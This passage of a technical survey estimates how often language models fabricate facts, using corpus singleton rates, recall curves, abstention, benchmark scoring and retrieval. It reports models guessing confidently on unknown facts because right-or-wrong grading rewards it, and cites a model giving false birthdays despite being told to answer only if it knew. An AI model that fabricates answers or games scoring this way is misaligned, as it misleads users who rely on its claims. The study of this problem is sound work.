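where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on a topic with a hundred. Ten times as many works on a topic improve the score about as much as doubling the size of the model.

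Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in scores, and adding frequency raises this to 60%. Training methods account for some of the rest, since scores differed by as much as 0.23 between models of the same size. A developer with a single model can't use differences in model size to rank topics, so the correlation between frequency and score within each model is more relevant. It was positive for 37 of the 38 models, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. That is good enough to tell climate change from rural school dropout, but not to order topics of similar frequency.

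The number of works on a topic is also quite different from a singleton rate. A larger literature gives a model more text to learn from, but it also contains more papers, many of which a corpus may mention only once. The models also chose which references to give and could favour famous ones. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how either model would do on a random paper.

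Fabrication rates also differ between fields. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that models fabricated 26.6% of references in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The paper attributes this to training corpora containing much more AI research than structural engineering. This is plausible, but the paper infers it from where each field publishes rather than from corpus counts.

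Citations don't fully explain how the fields rank by error rate in Zhong and colleagues' data. The physics papers averaged 297 citations, fewer than in any other field except materials science. Yet physics and computer science had the lowest error rates, while materials science and chemistry had the highest. Physicists post many of their papers on free servers, so physics papers may get more mentions on the web than their citations suggest. Counting mentions directly would test this explanation.

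### Coverage as a warning sign for single answers

Zhang and colleagues used the training corpus to look for errors in individual answers. They tested two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and counted how often phrases from each question appear in the models' 1.3 trillion training tokens. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher count than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

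In the 7-billion-parameter model, question counts scored about 0.6 on two sets of general-knowledge questions. They had no measurable value on a third set, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer. This fits the theory, because the prompt supplies the fact. On all three sets, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than any count did.

Combining corpus counts with the model's confidence in its answer helped a little. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a simple classifier identified wrong answers with 77.3% accuracy from confidence alone, and 78.1% when it also used counts and the probability of the question. On NQ-Open, a harder set based on search queries, the same change raised accuracy from 58.8% to 72.7%. However, the NQ-Open results varied widely between runs, and a single cutoff on the model's confidence reached 64.2%.

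Phrase counts are a crude measure of whether a corpus states a fact. Of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, 44% never appear in the corpus, and many of these are ordinary English. A question can also consist entirely of common phrases even if the corpus doesn't contain its answer. The weak result therefore doesn't rule out forecasts based on properly extracted facts. Forecasting errors for a whole domain is also easier than flagging a single answer, because averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise.

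### Medical codes

One recent test found almost no relation between frequency and fabrication. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical concepts with a numeric code for each. The models were given hospital discharge summaries with the medical terms pointed out, and were asked for the codes. Between 13.6% and 19.3% of the codes they produced did not exist in the current US edition of SNOMED CT.

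Born and colleagues estimated how common each concept is by running a commercial program over 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its share of nonexistent codes was −0.04, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation.

The most likely reason is that they counted something other than the fact the models had to recall. A doctor writes "hypertension" in a discharge summary, not the code for hypertension. The pairing of concept and code appears mainly in coding manuals and databases, where a rare disease may have as many entries as a common one. Hospital notes are also mostly confidential, so their frequencies may differ from those in a web corpus.

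The measure of error was also narrow, because it counted only nonexistent codes. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong code for 55% of the terms, but only a quarter of its wrong codes were nonexistent. The rest were real codes for other concepts, which are also plausible but false answers. If rare concepts lead mainly to mistakes of this kind, the correlation would not reflect them. Some of the nonexistent codes were retired or came from another country's edition, so a model may have reproduced them accurately from its training text.

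The task also requires more than recall, because a model has to work out from the note which concept applies and then write a long numeric code that one wrong digit can make invalid. Finally, Born and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures linear relationships and gives a few very common concepts great influence. A rank correlation would be a fairer test of whether models make more errors on rarer concepts. The result is a good reason to count occurrences of the exact fact needed to answer a question, but it is weak evidence that the frequency of that fact doesn't matter.

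### Facts in the corpus that models fail to recall

The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the corpus, but models also make mistakes about facts that are in it. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured such mistakes with real singletons. They searched the public training corpus of the OLMo 2 model family for entities whose names appear exactly once. They had another model write a four-option multiple-choice question from the passage about each entity, and did the same for frequently mentioned entities.

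A model that knows nothing will get 25% of such questions right. The figures in brackets correct for this by subtracting 25 points and dividing by 75%.

| Model size | Entities mentioned once | Frequent entities |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 53.6% (38%) | 86.5% (82%) |
| 13 billion | 60.9% (48%) | 87.7% (84%) |
| 32 billion | 68.2% (58%) | 92.2% (90%) |

Larger models retained more of the facts mentioned only once, but even the largest missed many of them. The corrected figures are probably too high, because a model can sometimes rule out wrong options without knowing the answer. On questions about events after their training, the OLMo 2 models scored between 33% and 44%, even though Ye and colleagues had removed every question that a model could answer without seeing the options.

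Models do much worse when they have to produce an answer than when they can pick one from a list, so a forecast for multiple-choice questions would be far too optimistic for open ones. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o four lists of authors for each paper and asked it to pick the right one. For papers with 0–2 citations, it scored 79% after correction for guessing, though it could name almost none of the authors without the lists. Its score fell but stayed far above chance when a wrong list differed from the right one only by including a real collaborator of the first author. The fall suggests that part of the score came from knowing who works on a subject.

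### How many mentions a fact needs

Researchers can measure retention more precisely by inserting invented facts into a corpus a set number of times. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, added biographies of 20,000 invented people to web text, for a total of a billion tokens. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. Models with about 42 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 appearances.

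The number of times a fact must appear before a model recalls it also depends on how developers train the model. When Lu and Zhang did most of the training calculations with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the models needed about 1.5 times as many appearances to reach the same recall, though average prediction loss differed by only about 2%. Two models trained on the same corpus can therefore have nearly the same loss but different fabrication rates, and corpus counts would not show the difference.

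In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters improved quickly over the first 300 appearances of an invented fact and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper also cites an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li found near-perfect memorisation after 1,000 appearances. Studies of natural text report even slower learning, but they often count mentions of an entity rather than of the fact, so a page that mentions Ana Silva would count even if it didn't give her birthday.

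Some appearances of a fact teach a model more than others. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models were better at applying a fact after training on varied restatements, questions and implications of it than after training on one repeated sentence. Fifty copies of one obituary may therefore teach a model less than fifty separately written articles, though they probably teach it more than a single copy.

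There is also no sharp threshold in the number of appearances a model needs to learn a fact. The one-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* (2025) learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore treats recall as a curve that depends on the number of appearances. Outsiders cannot measure this curve directly for the largest commercial models because the companies keep their corpora private. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that large models need far fewer appearances than Lu and Zhang's small ones, although the two studies used different kinds of question.

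### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li also estimated that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A birthday is one of 365 dates, so storing it takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store at most about 235 million birthdays, and the 3,000 in the running example would need only about 13,000 parameters.

These limits are generous because they leave out the capacity needed to link each date to a name and assume that the model stores nothing else. A real model also has to store grammar, programming and every other subject in its corpus. The two-bit figure also comes from artificial data with many repetitions, so it describes how much a model can hold after ample training rather than how much it keeps from one mention.

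Smith and colleagues suggest that a model represents more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the facts' representations overlap and interfere. More mentions strengthen a fact's signal, while more parameters reduce the interference. In their account, the model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference, which would explain why larger models recall papers with fewer citations. Their data fit this account but don't establish it, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

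### Adjusting the estimate for retention

If we know how many mentions a model needs, we can extend the Good–Turing estimate to include facts it fails to retain. Suppose the model learns a fact only if the corpus mentions it at least k times. Take one mention out of the corpus and use it as the next question. If its fact appears r times in the whole corpus, r − 1 mentions remain, and the model fails if r − 1 is less than k. The model therefore fails on facts that appear at most k times in the whole corpus. Repeating this for every mention gives

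mass at risk ≈ (N₁ + 2N₂ + … + kNₖ) / n,

which is the share of mentions that belong to facts seen at most k times. With k = 1, it is the ordinary singleton rate. In the running example, the results are as follows.

| Mentions needed (k) | Mentions of people seen at most k times | Mass at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 15% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 25% |
| 3 | 3,250 | 32.5% |
| 4 | 3,850 | 38.5% |
| 5 | 4,350 | 43.5% |

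For k = 2, the mass at risk is about 25%, the sum of the 15% unseen mass and the share of future mentions that go to people who appear once in the corpus. That share is only about 10%, although these people account for 15% of the corpus's mentions, so adding 15% for them would overstate the total. If the model needed 100 mentions, like the weakest learners in the experiments above, the mass at risk would be over 70%.

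A recall curve gives a more realistic forecast than a fixed threshold. Let cⱼ be the share of facts with j mentions that the model answers correctly. Then

forecast error rate ≈ Σ (1 − cᵣ₋₁) × rNᵣ / n,

where the sum covers every r from 1 upwards. We can try this with Ye and colleagues' corrected figures for the 32-billion-parameter model, using 58% for facts with one mention and, optimistically, 90% for all facts with two or more. About 15% of future mentions concern unseen people, 10% concern people seen once, and 75% concern people seen more often. If the model gets every unseen birthday wrong, the forecast is 15% + 4.2% + 7.5%, or 26.7%. This is nearly twice the singleton rate, and since the figures come from multiple-choice questions, the rate for open questions would probably be higher.

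The counts Nᵣ should still leave out copies. But copies may help a model remember a fact, so the recall curve should reflect how many times the model trained on each fact, including copies and repeated passes through the corpus.

The estimate also becomes noisier as k grows, because replacing one mention can change the number of mentions at risk by up to k + 1. A bigger drawback is that the curve has to come from tests of the model or a similar one, so the result is no longer a forecast from the corpus alone. The result also assumes that the model answers every question, but a model that abstains on facts it hasn't retained will fabricate less.

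### Errors about facts that models know

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even when they have retained all the facts they need. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. On 2,925 such questions, versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the same model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

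Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to strong associations in the training data. In one of their examples, a model must choose which physicist did not formulate special relativity, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The corpus links Einstein with relativity so often that the model may choose him despite the word "not".

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the role of frequency directly. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in one. They then further trained three existing models, varying how often the text linked one of the shared facts to one person rather than the other. The more lopsided the training, the more the models favoured the person more often linked to that fact, although it was true of both.

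Frequency causes this kind of error by making a competing association too strong. Both scientists may appear thousands of times in the corpus, so neither the singleton rate nor the adjusted estimate would predict the mistake. This problem should be less common with simple questions about birthdays than with questions that combine several facts.

### Three claims about forecasting

Models miss rare facts more often than common ones, and the evidence for this is strong. The pattern holds across all the fields and models that Zhong and colleagues tested, and for real singletons in OLMo 2. Lu and Zhang set the frequencies themselves, so their results also show that frequency causes the difference, at least in small models. The medical codes are the main exception, and the choice of what to count probably explains much of that exception.

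It is less certain that domains with higher singleton rates have higher fabrication rates. Miao and Kearns raised fabrication by raising the singleton rate within a domain, but natural domains differ in many other ways, such as how many answers are plausible, whether a model can infer part of the answer, and whether the answer is a long list of names. When Zhong and colleagues asked who wrote a single-author paper, the models gave an average of 2.5 names, 2.3 of them false, an error that has more to do with the form of the answer than with corpus counts.

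Even so, large differences between singleton rates should be informative. A developer can reasonably expect more errors in a domain with a rate of 15% than in one with a rate of 0.02%. But they have little basis for expecting more errors at 15% than at 12%, because differences in retention or question type could easily outweigh a gap of three percentage points.

The singleton rate usually underestimates the fabrication rate of a model that always answers, because it leaves out errors about facts that the model failed to retain and about facts it knows. Abstention and any pattern that helps a model guess lower the fabrication rate, but they don't necessarily offset the errors left out.

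### A test across domains

There appears to be no published study that counts singletons in several natural domains of one corpus and compares the rates with a model's fabrication rates. Miao and Kearns, and later Uzunoglu and colleagues, set the singleton rates by hand, while Smith and colleagues compared topics without counting singletons. A direct test would be feasible with an open corpus:

1. Set aside a random sample of pages before training, keeping copies of the same page together.
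2. Choose about 50 domains of arbitrary facts in advance, such as birth dates, book publishers and the authors of papers.
3. Estimate each domain's singleton rate from 400 randomly drawn mentions in the training pages.
4. Turn 400 facts per domain from the reserved pages into questions, and put them to the base model.
5. Record false answers as a share of all questions, and report abstentions separately.

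Questions from the reserved pages would follow the same distribution as the training text, as the theory requires. Researchers could begin with a model of about a billion parameters, the size that *LMEnt* uses to trace facts back to training text. They should publish their forecasts before questioning the model, so that they can't adjust the domains or the counting rules to fit the results.

Estimating the correlation precisely requires many domains. With 24 domains, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation from 0.12 to 0.75. With 50 domains, the range is 0.26 to 0.68, which is still wide but excludes a very weak relation.

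A rank correlation would show whether singleton rates rank the domains correctly by fabrication rate. Researchers should compare it with the correlation for a simpler measure, such as the average number of mentions per fact, because counting singletons is worthwhile only if it predicts errors better. To test whether the singleton rate can predict how much a model fabricates, they could fit a recall curve on half the domains and use the adjusted estimate to forecast fabrication in the other half. A single correction would be enough if fabrication exceeded the singleton rate by a similar amount in every domain. If the gap varied widely, the singleton rate would at best be useful for ranking domains.

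## How abstention changes the bound

The bounds apply to calibrated models, but developers don't have to release a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never fabricates. It has a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8 and a database for a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from their theorem that hallucination is inevitable.

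### Two meanings of calibration

Suppose a model correctly states every birthday that appears in the running example's corpus and abstains on the 15% that are missing. In the bound for questions and answers, the miscalibration term δ is then also 15 percentage points. It cancels the unseen-fact mass, so the bound no longer guarantees a minimum fabrication rate.

Miscalibration in this sense means only that the model abstains more often than its source does. The model's stated confidence can still be calibrated, however often it abstains. If asked how likely its best guess is to be right, it could correctly answer 100% for Ana, whose birthday is in the corpus, and 1 in 365 for Finn, whose birthday isn't.

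Post-training can affect both kinds of calibration. Kalai and Vempala interpret GPT-4's loss of calibration after reinforcement learning as a consequence of reducing hallucinations. That evidence is fairly weak, because the test was multiple-choice and allowed only the responses A, B, C and D, so abstention can't explain the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made a model's confidence less accurate. This kind of miscalibration is harmful because abstaining at the right times depends on accurate confidence.

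### Splitting the fabrication rate

We can write the fabrication rate, as a share of all questions including abstentions, as a product:

fabrication rate = share of questions the model can't answer correctly × share of those on which it guesses.

A model's fabrication rate is roughly the share of questions whose answers it doesn't know, multiplied by the share of those questions it answers anyway. This ignores lucky guesses, which for birthdays are only 1 in 365. Corpus counts help predict the first share, which includes both facts missing from the corpus and facts the model failed to retain. Training and instructions determine the second. Instructions alone may not be enough to make a model abstain. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday after being told to answer only if it knew.

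Suppose the model in the running example abstains on 80% of questions about unseen birthdays. It also abstains on 5% of questions about birthdays in its corpus, because it can't always distinguish the two.

| Birthday | Model's response | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the corpus | Guesses | 3% |
| Not in the corpus | Abstains | 12% |
| In the corpus | Answers correctly | 80.75% |
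| In the corpus | Abstains | 4.25% |

Abstention cuts fabrications from 15% of all questions to 3%, but the model also loses correct answers on 4.25% of questions. The bound for questions and answers falls too. If the model spreads its guesses evenly over all dates, δ is 16.25 percentage points and the minimum fabrication rate guaranteed by the bound is about 2.5%, just below the actual 3%.

The same calculation works when we include facts the model saw but didn't retain. The recall figures for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave a forecast fabrication rate of 26.7% if the model answered every question. If it guessed on only 20% of the questions it would get wrong, the rate would fall to about 5.3% of all questions.

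### How often models guessed in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures both factors. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, models answer factual questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 questions, and models answer them without tools. The first factor is one minus accuracy. The second is the "hallucination rate", which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The product of the two factors is the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly.

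The figures for the Gemini and Claude models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The Gemini models ran at high effort and the other two at maximum effort.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions not answered correctly | Guesses on those questions | False answers, share of all questions |
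|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 52% | 4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 42% | 11% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 35% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | above 65% | below 35% | 59% | below 21% |

We can work out the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 from its net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If A is its accuracy, then A − 0.5(1 − A) = 0.48, so A is about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it must have been more accurate than Opus 5.5. If its accuracy was 68%, the highest before its release, it gave false answers to about 19% of all questions.

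The first factor varies about 1.5-fold across these models, and the second about 15-fold. Gemini 4 Argon answered the fewest questions correctly but also gave the fewest false answers.

Guessing can also change a lot between models without much change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI reduced the guess rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. On the current version, the rate rose again, from 50% in GPT-6 Astra to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra.

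A model can have a low guess rate and still know little. The lowest rate on the earlier test was at one point 1%, which Artificial Analysis recorded for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that always abstains would score 0%. Unnecessary abstentions also lower the measured rate, because they increase the number of responses that aren't correct. The model in the running example guesses on 20% of the birthdays it doesn't know, but its measured rate would be 3 / 19.25, or 15.6%.

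### Telling known facts from unknown ones

A model can abstain selectively only if something distinguishes the facts it knows from those it doesn't. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detect hallucinations using only the model's internal state, token probabilities or answers to further questions. They find this unsurprising, since even an ideal model would hallucinate if its goal were to predict text.

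How many correct answers the model loses by abstaining depends on the quality of this signal. We can measure that quality by the AUROC, this time comparing the model's confidence about known and unknown facts. Suppose confidence follows a bell curve for known birthdays and another of the same width for unknown ones, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below a cutoff. This table shows how many correct answers the running example's model would lose, as a share of all questions, by reducing fabrications from 15% to 3% or 1%.

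| AUROC | Correct answers lost at 3% fabrications | Correct answers lost at 1% fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 4.25% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 32% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 53% |
| 0.50 (no signal) | 68% | 79% |

The 4.25% loss therefore requires a very good signal. Even with that signal, the number of lost answers more than triples when the model cuts fabrications from 3% to 1%. With an AUROC of 0.80, the model would have to withhold more than a third of the birthdays it knows to cut fabrications to 3%.

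Measurements on small models suggest a much weaker signal. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model's confidence alone identified wrong answers to trivia questions with about 77% accuracy. If a signal were that accurate for both known and unknown birthdays, a model that used it to decide when to abstain would still fabricate answers to 3.5% of all questions and would withhold correct answers to about 20%.

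The AA-Omniscience results suggest that some large models do better. Gemini 4 Argon was right on about 96% of the questions it answered, compared with 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79% for Claude Opus 5.5. These percentages depend on both how cautious each model is and how well it judges its own knowledge. The published results can't separate the two, because a model that abstained might have answered correctly.

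For example, suppose Gemini 4 Carbon could have answered 65% of the questions correctly rather than the 58% it did. If we ignore partial answers, it abstained on 11% of the questions it could have answered correctly and gave wrong answers to 13% of the rest. Under the bell-curve assumption, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.95. If it could have answered 75%, the AUROC would be about 0.88. Testers could narrow down the estimate by asking every question twice, once with abstention allowed and once requiring an answer.

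### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most tests reward it. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

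In the running example, the model that always answers is 85% accurate, while the one that abstains is 80.75% accurate, even though it fabricates only a fifth as often. A developer choosing by accuracy would pick the model that always answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

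Their solution is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues' paper gives 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Some examinations already deduct points for errors, including India's JEE and, in the past, the American SAT.

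Artificial Analysis (2025) calculates its net measure by adding one point for a correct answer, subtracting one for an incorrect answer and giving zero for an abstention, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The choice of penalty can change which model ranks first. These are approximate scores out of 100, calculated from each model's October results.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
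|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 50% | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Opus 5.5 scores highest when errors carry no penalty, Carbon when the penalty is 1 or 3, and Argon when it is 9. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus 5.5, which might have abstained more if the instructions had announced a penalty of 9.

For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want every question to include its confidence threshold. A single model could then do best at every threshold by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise, a property they call behavioural calibration. An auditor can test for it by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing the accuracy and error rates. At a threshold of 90%, for instance, at least 90% of the answers the model gives should be correct.

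### Objections to changing the scoring

Kalai and colleagues want developers of mainstream benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, to add confidence targets. They argue that the many existing tests that penalise hallucinations can't outweigh the much larger number that reward guessing.

Artificial Analysis has taken a step in this direction. Its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to avoiding wrong answers, measured as one minus the guess rate. If A is a model's accuracy and H its guess rate, an extra guess raises the combined score only if its chance of being right is above

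1 / (2(1 − A) + 1 − H).

This is about 58% for a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results and 83% for one with Opus 5.5's. However, the same index gives 10% of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam in which half the questions test knowledge and a wrong guess loses no points. The index as a whole therefore still rewards guessing on some factual questions.

Another objection is that no single penalty suits every use. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong date in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the user and the task. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold allows fair grading if the instructions state it. That is a good answer for comparing models, but a hospital would still have to choose its own threshold before using a model.

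Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are too few categories. A model could answer that Adam Kalai was born in autumn, which is true and more useful than an abstention. It could also leave out a doubtful detail or reply with a clarifying question. Their scheme doesn't cover these responses, though they argue that giving credit for "I don't know" is better than recognising only right and wrong answers.

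The causal claim is harder to assess, because the scoring argument proves that guessing maximises a model's score on a binary test but doesn't show how much those tests influence post-training. Google produced a model that guesses on only 4% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and OpenAI nearly halved its guess rate in one generation, so developers can reduce guessing while most benchmarks still reward it. A better test would be to post-train copies of one base model with different penalties for errors and compare their guess rates.

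### Forecasting a model that abstains

Because guess rates vary so much between models, we can't predict how often a finished chatbot will fabricate from the corpus alone. If 15% of birthdays are missing, a model that guesses on 4% of them will fabricate on 0.6% of all birthday questions, and one that guesses on 59% will fabricate on 8.9%. These rates are only illustrations, because models may guess more or less often about birthdays than about the subjects in AA-Omniscience.

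For a calibrated base model, the singleton rate is approximately a lower bound on the fabrication rate. If a model can abstain, the first factor is an upper bound on its fabrication rate, because the model can't give false answers to more questions than it fails to answer correctly. The singleton rate covers only part of that factor, so by itself it is neither a lower nor an upper bound for such a model.

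A developer can measure the guess rate by asking the model, for example, 400 questions whose answers they know are missing from the corpus and counting how many it answers anyway. If it guesses on 20% of them, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points. Multiplying that rate by an unseen mass of 15% gives a forecast fabrication rate of 3%, plus or minus 0.6 points, before adding errors about facts the model saw but didn't retain.

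Domains can be ranked by unseen mass without measuring guess rates if the model guesses at a similar rate in all of them, but it may not. Suppose the corpus lacks 30% of book publishers and the model guesses on 10% of those, while it lacks 15% of birthdays and the model guesses on 40% of them. The fabrication rates from missing facts are then 3% for publishers and 6% for birthdays, which reverses their order by unseen mass. The ranking is safer when the unseen masses differ greatly. If the unseen mass is 15% for birthdays and 0.02% for capitals, missing facts would cause more fabrications about birthdays even if the model were 15 times as likely to guess a missing capital.

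## How retrieval changes the bound

A model that abstains when asked for a birthday missing from its training corpus avoids giving a false date, but the user still doesn't learn the true one. Retrieval can supply it. Before the model answers, a program searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The model can then copy the birthday from those passages.

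With retrieval, a fact counts as unseen only if it is in neither the corpus nor the collection being searched. This can only lower the unseen mass, but the fabrication rate may still rise because the search may miss the right document, the model may misread it, or a wrong document may lead the model to get a fact wrong that it knew.

### What remains after a search

Let u be the unseen mass of the corpus and c the share of it that the collection covers. The search finds a share f of the covered facts, and the model uses a share r of those correctly. Retrieval also spoils a share h of the answers the model already knew. If the model answers every question and we ignore lucky guesses,

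fabrication rate = u(1 − c) + uc(1 − f) + ucf(1 − r) + (1 − u)h.

In the running example u is 15%. Suppose that c is 80%, f is 90% and r is 95%.

| Why the answer is wrong | Calculation | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is in neither the corpus nor the collection | 15% × 20% | 3.0% |
| The search misses the document | 15% × 80% × 10% | 1.2% |
| The model misreads the document | 15% × 80% × 90% × 5% | 0.5% |
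| **Total before harm to known answers** | | **4.7%** |

Retrieval removes about two thirds of the fabrications. If it makes 2% of the model's otherwise correct answers wrong, the fabrication rate rises to 6.4%. If it does this to more than 12% of them, the model would do better without retrieval.

In this example, raising coverage from 80% to 90% would remove 1.3 percentage points of fabrication, more than the 1.1 points a perfect search program would remove. Having the model abstain when the search finds nothing could prevent most of the errors in the first two rows. It would prevent few misreading errors, because in those cases the model has a document that seems to support its answer.

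### Searching the training corpus again

A collection built only from the training corpus can't supply a fact that the corpus lacks, so c is zero. It can still help with facts the model saw but didn't retain. With the recall figures for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the forecast fabrication rate was 26.7%. Facts in the corpus accounted for 11.7 points of that, and facts missing from it accounted for the other 15, which even a perfect search couldn't reduce. If the search finds 90% of the facts in the corpus and the model correctly uses 95% of what the search finds, the 11.7 points shrink to 1.7 and the total falls to 16.7%.

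Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters and then let them search their training datasets, as described in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. The smallest model, searching only text it had trained on, correctly answered 33.9% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model, answered 1.5% correctly without retrieval. The models differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that training leaves many facts in the corpus unlearned. On MMLU, a broad exam, retrieval helped the five models about as much as training them with 4.9 times the compute would have. For the largest model, the multiplier was only 2.9, probably because larger models retain more.

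Retrieval may provide most of its benefit even without new documents. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared searching a model's own training text with searching pages held out from training. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, searching the training text gave 72–92% of the improvement that searching the held-out pages gave. The study measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, so the result doesn't translate directly into a fabrication rate.

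The new pages also came from the same web dataset as the training text, so they probably repeated many of the same facts. If birthdays follow the power law with α = 0.5, a second sample as large as the running example's corpus would reduce the unseen mass only from 15% to 10.6%, covering 29% of what was missing. A different kind of source, such as a civil register, would probably cover more of the missing facts.

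### What the collection leaves out

Fang and colleagues also measured the effect of coverage. They kept Llama 3.1 8B and the search method fixed and changed only the collection.

| Collection | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, standard extraction from November 2023 | 55.4% |
| Wikipedia, standard extraction from June 2025 | 59.1% |
| Wikipedia, their own extraction from June 2025 | 69.0% |
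| Their extraction plus web pages, papers and other sources | 73.7% |
| Their extraction plus the other pages that SimpleQA lists as sources | 85.2% |

The standard extractions often omit tables and the boxes of key facts beside an article. Birthdays often appear in those boxes, so a collection can include a person's page and still lack the birthday. The last collection should contain nearly every answer. If it does, the remaining 15% error rate comes from searching and reading, which would make f × r about 85%, close to the 90% × 95% in the worked example.

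A developer can estimate c with the same lookup test that measures gaps in the corpus. If the collection contains answers to 320 of 400 questions that the corpus can't answer, coverage is 80%, with a 95% margin of about four percentage points. The test should use only questions the corpus can't answer, because coverage of all questions can be much higher than c. Suppose the corpus lacks 15% of the birthdays users ask about. A collection with 95% of all the birthdays covers only two thirds of that 15% if the corpus also lacks the 5% missing from the collection.

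The singleton rate can also reveal gaps in some collections. For an archive of local newspapers, it estimates the chance that the next article will mention a birthday the archive lacks. In a register that lists everyone once, the entries aren't independent draws, so the rate would be 100% even if the register were complete. A low rate in the newspaper archive also doesn't mean that the archive fills the gaps in the corpus, since both may cover the same well-known people.

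### Comparing two sources

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a later catch have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for facts. If the collection has A facts, another source has B, and M facts are in both, then

total number of facts ≈ A × B / M, and

coverage of the collection ≈ M / B.

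For example, an encyclopedia gives the birthdays of 4,000 people from one town, a newspaper archive gives 2,000, and 1,600 are in both. The encyclopedia then covers about 80% of the town, which has about 5,000 people.

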